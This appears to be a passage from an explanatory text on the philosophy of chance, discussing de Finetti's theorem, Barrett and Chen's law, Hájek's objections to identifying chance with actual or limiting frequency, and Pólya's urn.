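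The proof does not show whether Sam or Tom is right. Barrett and Chen think that subjectivists who find ordinary chances obscure could accept a law of this kind as a precise description of the pattern they expect. A realist can hold that the law governs the coin and produces the pattern.

### Chance and limiting frequency

Neither de Finetti's theorem nor Barrett and Chen's proof establishes that chance *is* limiting frequency, even if the limiting frequency must equal the probability in the law. Equating the two might seem simpler, and it would make de Finetti's θ an objective chance, but it is a further claim. Barrett and Chen's law includes a probability assignment, and the history of the world has to be random relative to that assignment. They do not define the assignment by counting results.

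The philosopher Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments in 1997 against identifying chance with actual relative frequency, and fifteen more in 2009 against identifying it with limiting frequency in hypothetical trials. One difficulty with the hypothetical version is that nobody can toss a coin forever, so chance would have to be the frequency that would result if someone did. Lewis denies that there is such a frequency. If the tosses really are a matter of chance, an endless series could go in countless ways, with different limits, and there is no fact about which would have happened.

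A limiting frequency also depends on the order of the trials, as Hájek stresses. In the endless series WBWBWB… the limiting frequency of white is 1/2. Because there are infinitely many whites and blacks, the same results can be rearranged as WWBWWB…, using each exactly once, and the limiting frequency becomes 2/3. Exchangeability does not prevent this, because it covers only rearrangements that move finitely many trials, and those never change the limit. If chance were limiting frequency, the chance of white would depend on the order in which someone listed the trials, which seems irrelevant to how likely any one of them was to come out white.

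Defining chance as the actual frequency in a finite series has a different problem. If the chance of heads were the share of heads in 1,000 tosses, and that chance were 1/2, the first 999 results would determine the last one. The tosses would therefore not be independent given the chance, but Sam's way of learning about chances assumes they are.

Even if chances exist, θ need not be one of them. In Pólya's urn, the chance of white on the first draw is 1/2 even if the limiting frequency, and therefore θ, turns out to be 0.8. Sam can equate θ with the chance of heads for his bent coin only because he thinks the chance is the same on every toss, whatever happened on the others.
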